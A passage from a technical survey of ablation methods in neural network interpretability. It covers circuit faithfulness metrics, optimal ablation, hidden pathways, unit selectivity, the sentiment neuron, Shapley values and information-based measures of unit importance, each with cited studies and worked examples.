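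Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores. Some combinations of these changes gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit rated the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name higher. Miller and colleagues were particularly concerned that the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median score well above 100 per cent.

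The result even depended on whether researchers averaged the gaps before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the gap between the two names is 1 on one sentence and 9 on another in the full model, and 2 and 6 in the circuit. Averaging the gaps first gives 4 for the circuit and 5 for the full model, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200 and 67, which average 133 per cent. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on the real data. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

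Some of this variation arises because different ablation methods give the circuit different tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated the means from sentences that also required a name at the end. Mean ablation therefore preserved the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only had to choose the right one. With zero ablation, a circuit would also have to work out that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining the best circuit for a task requires specifying the ablation method.

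*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar problem. When researchers kept a circuit and ablated the rest of the model, the model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zero ablation, 5 per cent with mean ablation and 3 per cent with resampling. Zero ablation scored highest largely because it removed many parts outside the circuit that had been suppressing the prediction. But the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when the researchers ablated only the circuit.

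### Optimising the replacement

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that the network uses. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one, or receives contradictory signals that were absent from training. For example, the dog detector's activation is already 0 on photographs without dogs, so there is nothing to delete, and all the damage from mean ablation comes from spoofing.

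Their method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with h set to a, original output)

Here L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's. No other total method can give a lower average loss than the best constant. If a researcher draws the replacement at random, without regard to the input, the expected loss is an average of the losses for the individual constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. To find the constant, they start from the unit's mean and adjust it by the same kind of gradual optimisation used to train networks.

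They tested optimal ablation on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the same task of choosing between two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from a standard ablation does not come from losing the component's information.

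Even the best constant may give the network somewhat misleading information, as Li and Janson acknowledge. Which constant is best also depends on how we measure loss. For the dog detector, 0 is an optimal constant if we measure accuracy, but 1 is optimal if we measure the squared change in the score.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it as an option for finding circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used optimised constants to test whether circuits reproduce both a model's correct answers and its mistakes. The constants improved the match for some circuits in a programming task, but large gaps remained in the task with two names, so poor replacement values were evidently not the only problem.

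*Causal Mechanism Reduction* also allows a unit to be replaced with a weighted sum of the remaining units plus a constant. This tests whether the unit provides anything that the others do not. In the four-unit network from the previous section, h1 and h2 always have the same activation. Replacing h1 with the best constant still harms the output, but replacing it with h2 does not. This is not strictly an ablation, because the new value depends on the input.

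### From damage to function

Researchers rarely want to know only how much damage an ablation does. They usually want to draw a conclusion about the unit, and the full argument runs as follows:

1. Removing the unit impairs behaviour B.
2. The inserted value is not itself the cause of the impairment.
3. The remaining units work as before.
4. So the unit contributes to B.
5. So the unit computes B.

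An ablation shows impairment directly, but it needs a comparison because removing any part of a network may do some harm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing the same number and kind of parts chosen at random.

#### Whether the inserted value does the harm

Harm from the inserted value is harder to rule out. Even resampling, which uses only activations that the unit really has, may produce an unnatural combination with the other units' activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted as a point on a plane, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first unit's activation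 from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Such a combination is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that doesn't contribute to the behaviour on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell when this had happened in a real model.

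In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to identify interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism. They set the planted units' thresholds just above the highest input that any of their test sentences produced, so the units stayed inactive in normal use. They then replaced activations to try to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". If an intervention succeeded, they switched off the planted pathways and checked whether the answer changed back, which would show that the success had depended on those pathways.

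Two standard measures of how far inserted activations lie from natural ones did worse than chance at catching these cases on the pronoun task. Liu and Chen also tested a method that uses optimisation to find which part of the activations to replace. When the planted pathways produced unusual activity in individual units, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on the same task.

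These results show that hidden pathways can mislead researchers, but not how often this happens in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later units. Liu and Chen found more suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when they barred the optimisation from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their interventions also aimed to produce a particular answer, whereas most ablations only remove something. Setting a unit to zero involves no search, so it is probably less likely to exploit a hidden pathway. Optimal ablation involves a search, so it might carry the same risk as their interventions.

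#### Whether the other units work as before

An ablation doesn't change any weights, so every other unit still computes the same function of its inputs. In a plain stack of layers, the activations of earlier units and of units in the same layer also stay the same. But later units receive different inputs, and their responses may partly make up for the loss or make it worse. Other units may also carry the same information. A unit can therefore contribute to a behaviour even if removing it does no damage.

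If removing a unit harms performance and the replacement value c is not the cause, the unit contributes to the behaviour only in the sense that, on these inputs and by this measure, the network does better with the unit's real activation than with c.

#### Why contributing is not computing

A network with two units shows why the last step fails. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

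a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = a − 2b

| x1 | x2 | a | b | y | y without a | y without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Unit a counts how many inputs are 1, and unit b detects when both are. The network produces the answer only by combining them. Removing a causes mistakes on three of the four inputs, and removing b causes a mistake on one. Someone who saw only these overall error rates might conclude that the network does the task in a.

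Testing for sufficiency would correct this mistake, because neither unit can do the task alone. But sufficiency does not reveal the procedure either, because a complete network is always sufficient for its own behaviour, whatever procedure it uses.

A part may also be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for all of them. Li and Subramani tested for this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. They found a circuit for each task, then compared how much accuracy the model lost on that task when they removed its own circuit and when they removed the circuits for other tasks. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more on average with one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for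 all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But these neurons varied greatly between examples. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples of the task, compared with 89 per cent of heads and 78 per cent of MLP blocks. A researcher may therefore have to choose between parts that a task uses reliably and parts that are specific to it.

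### The microprocessor

The microprocessor experiment from the first section tests this argument. To lesion a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced its input high in the simulation, which kept it permanently on. They ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
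| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Ablating about nine in ten of the chip's transistors either made no difference to any game or stopped all three. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) A part can be necessary for a behaviour without computing it. Each of 186 transistors was necessary for only one game, but the chip has no transistors devoted to single games. Presumably, starting that game happened to require an operation that starting the others did not.

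The three choices in the definition matter here too. A transistor stuck on can keep interfering with the circuits around it, so this kind of lesion differs from removing the transistor. Forcing the transistors off might have produced quite different numbers. Because the test ended with the first frame, a transistor needed only later in a game would have counted as dispensable.

The tuning curves were no more informative. Jonas and Kording added up each transistor's switching over the previous 100 time steps and plotted it against the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn in *Space Invaders*. Some strongly tuned transistors had single-peaked curves and others had more complicated ones, much like those of neurons. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves mostly reflected differences between stages of the game.

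A chip is very different from a brain or a trained network. Engineers designed it from one type of transistor, each with three terminals, whereas a neuron or an artificial unit may receive signals from thousands of others. Jonas and Kording say we should be careful about generalising from the chip, but they argue that many of the differences should make it easier to understand, since it has few modules, behaves deterministically and allows any experiment. They see little reason to assume that the same methods would work better on a brain.

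This reply is somewhat persuasive, but a method can fail on an easier system because it suits a different kind of system. Removing parts may well be more informative in a network that spreads its work over many units and degrades gradually as it loses them than in a chip where removing any one of nearly half the transistors can stop everything.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better way to test the methods of systems neuroscience. Like brains, these networks combine weighted signals from many units, but researchers can observe and change everything in them. Nobody knows in advance what procedure a trained network follows, which Lindsay regards as an advantage. Researchers who know the right answer may unknowingly steer their analysis towards it, and may develop methods that can find only the simple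 mechanisms they expected. Lindsay suggests checking an explanation by using it to predict the results of new experiments. However, a wrong explanation can also make correct predictions, and a trained network has no known design to compare the explanation with.

### Networks with known algorithms

Miller and colleagues tested ablation on networks with a known design. They used Tracr, which converts short programs into the weights of a small transformer. One program reads a string of characters and computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

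In this network, one connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information and spoils the output, so the connection appears to be part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with that from a different string, where the positions are the same, so the output doesn't change and the connection appears irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the network depends on the position information but that information never varies between inputs.

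An earlier study concluded that three automatic methods for finding circuits were imperfect on this network and on one that reverses a sequence. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the study compared their results with the circuits that are correct under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate individual connections, then compared the results of all three with the circuits that are correct under resampling. Each method found those circuits exactly.

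This is much better than the outcome on the microprocessor, but the test was easier. The networks are tiny, and their weights came from a program rather than from training. The methods only had to identify which connections mattered, and a correct list of connections does not show that the network is calculating a proportion.

Tracr converts programs written in RASP into transformer weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes an attempt to do the reverse and convert a trained transformer into a RASP program. The method uses optimal ablation only in the first stage, to remove the parts that the network can do without. The later stages have to turn the remaining parts into a program.

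## Whether a unit's selectivity predicts the damage when it is removed

A unit that responds strongly to cats and hardly at all to anything else looks like the part of the network that recognises cats. Testing this idea by ablation requires one number for the unit's selectivity and another for the damage its removal does. The usual measure of selectivity is an index that Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience:

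selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μrest is its mean activation on all other classes. For a feature map, researchers first average the activation over every position in the image. In a ReLU network, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean activation on every class, to 1, for a unit that only one class activates.

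Suppose there are ten equally common classes, five of animals and five of vehicles. Unit S activates at 9 on cats and 1 on everything else, so its selectivity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Unit M activates at 9 on all five animals and 1 on all five vehicles. Its mean activation on the nine classes other than its top one, μrest, is (4 × 9 + 5 × 1)/9, or about 4.6, so its selectivity is 0.33.

Yet M carries more information about the class, 1 bit compared with about 0.47 for S. M's activation always halves the number of possible classes, whereas S's usually only rules out a cat. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of the index and got similar results when they repeated their analysis with a measure of information.

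The index is a purely upstream measure, so only experiments can settle whether selective units matter more to the output.

### Overall damage

Morcos and colleagues ran the experiment on three networks: a small one for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set one unit at a time to zero, because setting it to its mean activation did more harm, and recorded the effect on the loss for test images. They compared this damage with selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage and −1 if it always does less.

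The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the MNIST network, where removing many of the highly selective units made hardly any difference. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing others.

The correlation of −0.428 combines all the layers. Selectivity increased with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers. These two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. Later layers, where class-selective units are most common, showed no relationship, which suggests that selectivity there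 does not predict overall damage.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for the public, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference. The original study also suggested that highly selective units might harm performance. Its evidence was that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training and usually improves networks, also makes units less selective. This evidence is weak, since batch normalisation changes many other things too. Morcos and colleagues also warned that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, and that the results might not apply to simpler features.

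### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage should be measured on individual classes rather than by overall accuracy. They trained networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In a Places network, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

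The test set had 200 photographs for each of the 365 classes, or 73,000 in total. A 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels means 46 more mistakes, and a 15-point drop on bedrooms means 30 more. Those 76 mistakes are about 0.1 per cent of the test set. Because every class has the same number of photographs, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class drops, so a class that goes from perfect accuracy to zero lowers overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

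This averaging can also make selective units look less important than others. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy by 40 points on one of 365 equally sized classes and has no effect on the rest, while removing unit B lowers it by 1 point on every class. Overall accuracy drops by 0.11 points for A and 1 point for B, so B ranks first by overall damage, but A ranks first by the largest drop in any class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their Places network. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but caused larger drops in the class most affected.

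In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used MNIST to train a network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the second unit was easy to interpret but no more important than others. However, only about 11 per cent of the test images show a 1, so removing a unit that served only this digit could hardly have lowered overall accuracy more, even if the network then missed every 1.

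Using the largest of 365 drops is a statistical problem because some class will probably do badly by chance whatever a researcher removes. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the activations back. These ablations caused smaller class drops than removing real units did, so the damage to single classes reflects something about the units, not just the choice of the worst case.

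Selectivity also partly predicted which class removing a unit would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict each unit's most damaged class from its selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On units from two other networks, the classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for guessing.

### Removing several units for one class

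To find out how many units a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit lowered accuracy on that class most. On average, removing 5 units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference. Recognition of a scene therefore depends heavily on a small part of the layer, but the result doesn't show that selectivity identifies that part, because the procedure chose units by the damage they did.

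Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another Places network. They ranked the units by their importance to a class on training images and measured the damage from removing them on separate images, so quirks of the test images could not have influenced the ranking. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

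| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Within this layer, the 20 units were necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

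Removing the units must also have hurt accuracy on scenes other than ski resorts, because accuracy across all classes fell by 0.7 points, and losing the ski resort class completely could have lowered it by at most 0.27. This makes sense for a unit that responds to snow, which appears in many kinds of scene. Such a unit might score quite low on the selectivity index despite being easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched a visual concept more closely than units important to one class or none. Results about class selectivity therefore don't settle whether interpretable units matter, although Morcos and Barrett's phrase "cat neurons" makes selectivity and interpretability sound like the same property.

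*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) later reported class-specific damage outside vision. Removing neurons specific to certain classes from a general-purpose audio model impaired its recognition of those classes. In a test on emotional speech, accuracy fell for angry and happy voices but changed little for other emotions. Removing random neurons had no such effect.

### Training a network to be less selective

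Ablation measures how well a trained network performs without a unit that was there throughout training. This cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units, because a different network might have performed equally well without them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed the problem by changing the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

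loss = usual classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then raises the loss, and increases selectivity when α is positive. It can do this because the selectivity index has a derivative with respect to the weights. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective for a classifier to work. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

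| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | up 2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | down 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | down about 1 point |

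Increasing selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18's accuracy fell at even the smallest positive α tested, and dropped from about 52 per cent to about 25 per cent at α = 5.

A network could satisfy the penalty on selectivity and still have combinations of units that are highly selective. Suppose one unit has an activation of 2 on cats and 1 on everything else, which gives it a selectivity of 0.33, and another always has an activation of 1, which gives it a selectivity of 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 on cats and 0 on everything else, which is a selectivity of 1.

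Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores differences due only to linearly recombining the units. If the selectivity had only moved, networks trained with the penalty should have been as similar to ordinary networks as to one another, but they were less similar to ordinary networks. Second, they searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity into combinations. But it stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers, so at least the later layers could still have been using class-selective combinations.

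These results show that image classifiers can do without much of the selectivity that their units normally learn. They do not contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, which concern what an ordinarily trained network depends on. Such a network may rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, even if another network could learn to recognise them without one. Leavitt and Morcos also object that the class most damaged by removing a unit is not always the one the unit prefers, and that gains on other classes can offset the loss. Both points are true, but the loss on bedrooms remains.

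The claim that selectivity is unnecessary also needs a qualification, because selectivity seems to matter early in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the selectivity index while training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last of the network's four main blocks. Strongly penalizing selectivity in the first three blocks from the start of training lowered the final accuracy, but starting the penalty after even one pass left accuracy about the same as with no penalty.

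Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the earlier blocks of a finished network are largely left over from this brief period. Their ablations support this view. In the first three blocks, removing the most selective units first reduced overall accuracy less than removing units in random order. In the last block it reduced accuracy more, presumably because the layers closest to the output have to separate the classes. Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later layers of their networks, so the effect of depth on single-unit damage isn't consistent across studies. Ranadive and colleagues removed many units together, which may explain part of the difference.

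A weak correlation between selectivity and damage in these fairly small networks might not hold in larger ones. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons whose activations closely match those of a neuron in another, independently trained model. In vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and language models of up to 30 billion, these shared neurons became more selective as the models grew, while the rest remained less selective. But matching activations is an upstream measure, so it can't show which group matters more to the output.

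### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the best-known selective unit in a language model. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a text step by step and carries information forward, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units still had clearly different activations after favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used every unit. Radford and colleagues suggested that the unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment.

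In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by leaving out the sentiment neuron. A classifier that used all the other units scored 91.77 per cent on the same collection of film reviews, slightly better than the 91.46 per cent from the sentiment neuron alone. On a collection of shorter reviews, leaving the neuron out raised accuracy from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent, and 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment neuron. The neuron was an excellent indicator of sentiment, but the other units held much of the same information.

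Leavitt and Morcos cite this as an ablation with mixed results, but it differs from the ablations of image networks. Donnelly and Roegiest left the sentiment neuron in the language model and trained a new classifier each time on the remaining units. They therefore measured what a classifier can decode from the other units, not how removing the neuron affects the model's own predictions.

The original study provides better evidence about the unit's downstream effect. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 while the model was writing, the model produced favourable reviews. When they fixed it at −1, the model produced unfavourable reviews, although some included favourable sentences. The unit can therefore influence what the model writes, though other units may also carry the same information. Later work has looked for sentiment in directions instead of single units. *Linear Representations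 of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing such directions from the language model Pythia-2.8b lowered its accuracy at classifying reviews by 38 percentage points, to 62 per cent.

### Combining selectivity with activity

The selectivity index does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. A unit with a mean activation of 9 on cats and 1 on other classes has the same selectivity as one with means of 0.09 and 0.01. If their outgoing weights are equal, setting the first unit to zero removes a hundred times as much input from the next layer.

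In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether activity helps predict damage in four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each group into four by average activity. They removed one of the 16 resulting groups at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

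In all four networks, removing the units highest in both selectivity and activity did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it dropped the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the ranking of 1,000 classes. Removing the next groups usually did far less, so a researcher who sorted units by selectivity alone would have averaged a few important units with many that mattered little. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2, highly active units tended to matter even when they were less selective.

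Hayne and colleagues also trained probes to recognise each class from each group of units. The probes did well both on units that responded strongly to the class and on units that responded much more to other classes. Removing the second kind did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. A unit's low activation can be good evidence that a photograph shows a junco, but setting the unit to zero does little if its activation on juncos is already low.

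Hayne and colleagues measured selectivity as the difference between two mean activations, without dividing by their sum. A unit with very low activations can't score highly on this measure, so the measure depends partly on activity. Activity is also an imperfect substitute for downstream information. For example, unit h6 in the second section was highly active but had no effect on the output.

A more direct approach combines the unit's activity with an estimate of its effect on the output. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) does this for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The model fills in the hidden parts of radar images, and speckle, a grainy noise in these images, makes this harder. Singh and Krishna identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle. They then gave the model noisy scenes while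 setting chosen neurons to the activations they had on clean versions of the same scenes.

If the speckle-selective neurons were responsible for the harm, correcting them should have helped. It made the reconstructions slightly worse, by 2.5 per cent of the accuracy that the noise had cost. Correcting 64 other neurons in the first MLP block recovered 44.1 per cent of the loss. Singh and Krishna had chosen these with a score that, for each neuron, adds up the following quantity over the parts of the image:

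(clean activation − noisy activation) × ∂(reconstruction accuracy)/∂(activation)

The first factor, how much the noise changes the neuron, is upstream information, and the second, how much that change matters, is downstream information. For example, a neuron that changes by 10 with a derivative of 0.001 scores 0.01, while one that changes by 1 with a derivative of 0.1 scores 0.1. On another set of scenes, neurons chosen by this score recovered 44.7 per cent of the loss, compared with 29.1 per cent for the same number of neurons chosen only by how much the noise changed them. Random sets recovered between 0.2 and 5.1 per cent.

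The comparison with the 36 selective neurons is not quite even, because most of them were in later layers. Singh and Krishna therefore ran another test in deeper layers with equal numbers of neurons. Correcting the neurons chosen by the score recovered 18.8 per cent of the loss, while correcting those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1 per cent. The score has an advantage, though, because its second factor is calculated from the same accuracy measure that the experiment tries to improve. Correcting a neuron also tests something different from removing it. The speckle-selective neurons may still help the reconstruction, even if changing their response to speckle does not improve it.

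## Units that duplicate, replace or depend on one another

Removing one unit at a time can make a unit look more or less important than it is. Two networks of two units each show both mistakes. The performance score v is 1 when a network works and 0 when it fails. It is written v(12) for the intact network, v(1) with only unit 1 left, v(2) with only unit 2 left, and v(none) with both units removed.

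| Network | v(12) | v(1) | v(2) | v(none) | Cost of removing unit 1 | Cost of removing unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first network, ablating either unit alone does no damage, so a researcher who tested the units separately might conclude that both are useless. Leavitt and Morcos warn that such redundancy can hide a property that the network depends on. In the second network, each ablation lowers performance by 1, so the two losses add up to 2, although the intact network's performance is only 1.

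### The Shapley value and the interaction term

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a reward fairly among the players. To apply it to units, imagine removing all of them and then restoring them one at a time in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that unit returns:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(units restored before i, plus i) − v(units restored before i)]

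The score rises by 1 when the first unit is restored if either unit suffices, or when the second is restored if both are needed. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both networks.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, explain why this division is attractive. It is the only one in which the values add up to the performance of the whole network and three other conditions hold: a unit that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit's values for two scores, such as accuracy on two test images, add up to its value for the combined score.

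But the Shapley value hides the difference between the two networks. The interaction term reveals it:

interaction = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either unit suffices, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are needed. A negative interaction means the units can at least partly replace each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other. If the interaction is zero, their contributions add up.

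Both quantities take a lot of computation for large networks. There are 2ⁿ ways to keep some of n units and remove the rest, so 30 units allow more than a billion combinations. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 feature maps. Even testing every pair of these maps would require about 148 million joint ablations.

They estimated the Shapley values by sampling random orders in which to remove units. To save time, they stopped going through an order once the network was performing so badly that further removals could hardly matter, and they kept sampling only the units whose membership in the top 100 was still uncertain. In a smaller network, limiting which units were sampled cut the number of samples from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most feature maps, and stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*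 (2026) still reports that exact computation takes too much computing power to be practical, and uses the same kind of sampling.

Inception-v3 depended heavily on a few feature maps. Removing the 10 with the highest estimated Shapley values lowered its accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random ones made no difference.

### Removing units cumulatively

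Cumulative ablation takes less computation to deal with redundancy. The researcher ranks the units by some measure, removes them in that order without restoring any, and tracks how the error grows. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, chose this method because removing a single unit often has a negligible effect when a network has more units than it needs. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 to 50 networks for each setting. One of their rankings used mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class of the image.

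When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a digit-recognition network together, removing the least informative ones first did more harm than removing units at random. This agrees with the results of Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked the units in each layer separately in ReLU networks, removing the most informative units generally did the most harm.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses within each group. Differences between layers caused the reversal, as they did in the networks of Morcos and colleagues. The first layer detected general features that the rest of the network depended on, while units in deeper layers were individually more informative but often redundant. The relationship within layers was weaker in networks that used batch normalisation or a different nonlinearity, so it may not hold for every kind of network.

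The experiments also suggest how redundant units can be. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which had 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the 250 highest-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify images, even though 100 of those units were enough for full performance.

A ranking of individual units can still be wrong about combinations of units. If two units always have the same activation, both may rank highly even though the network needs only one of them. Now suppose two other units are each either on or off, and the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Both rank at the bottom because neither activation alone gives any information about the class, although together they determine it.

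### Information that only one unit carries

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose a measure that takes the other units into account. For each unit, they calculate how much information about the class would be lost if they could see every activation in the layer except that one:

information lost without unit i = I(all units; class) − I(all units except i; class)

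Here I is mutual information, and the measure is the result divided by the information in the whole layer. If three units are copies of one another, the measure is 0 for each, because the other two still carry the same information. If the class depends on whether an odd number of the three are on, the measure is 1 for each, because the other two alone carry no information about the class.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts the damage from an ablation. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of five units, and set each hidden unit to zero in turn. Spearman's correlation between the measure and the loss of accuracy was 0.72 across all 150 units, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 within individual layers. Simpler measures based on weights or activations mostly failed to predict the damage.

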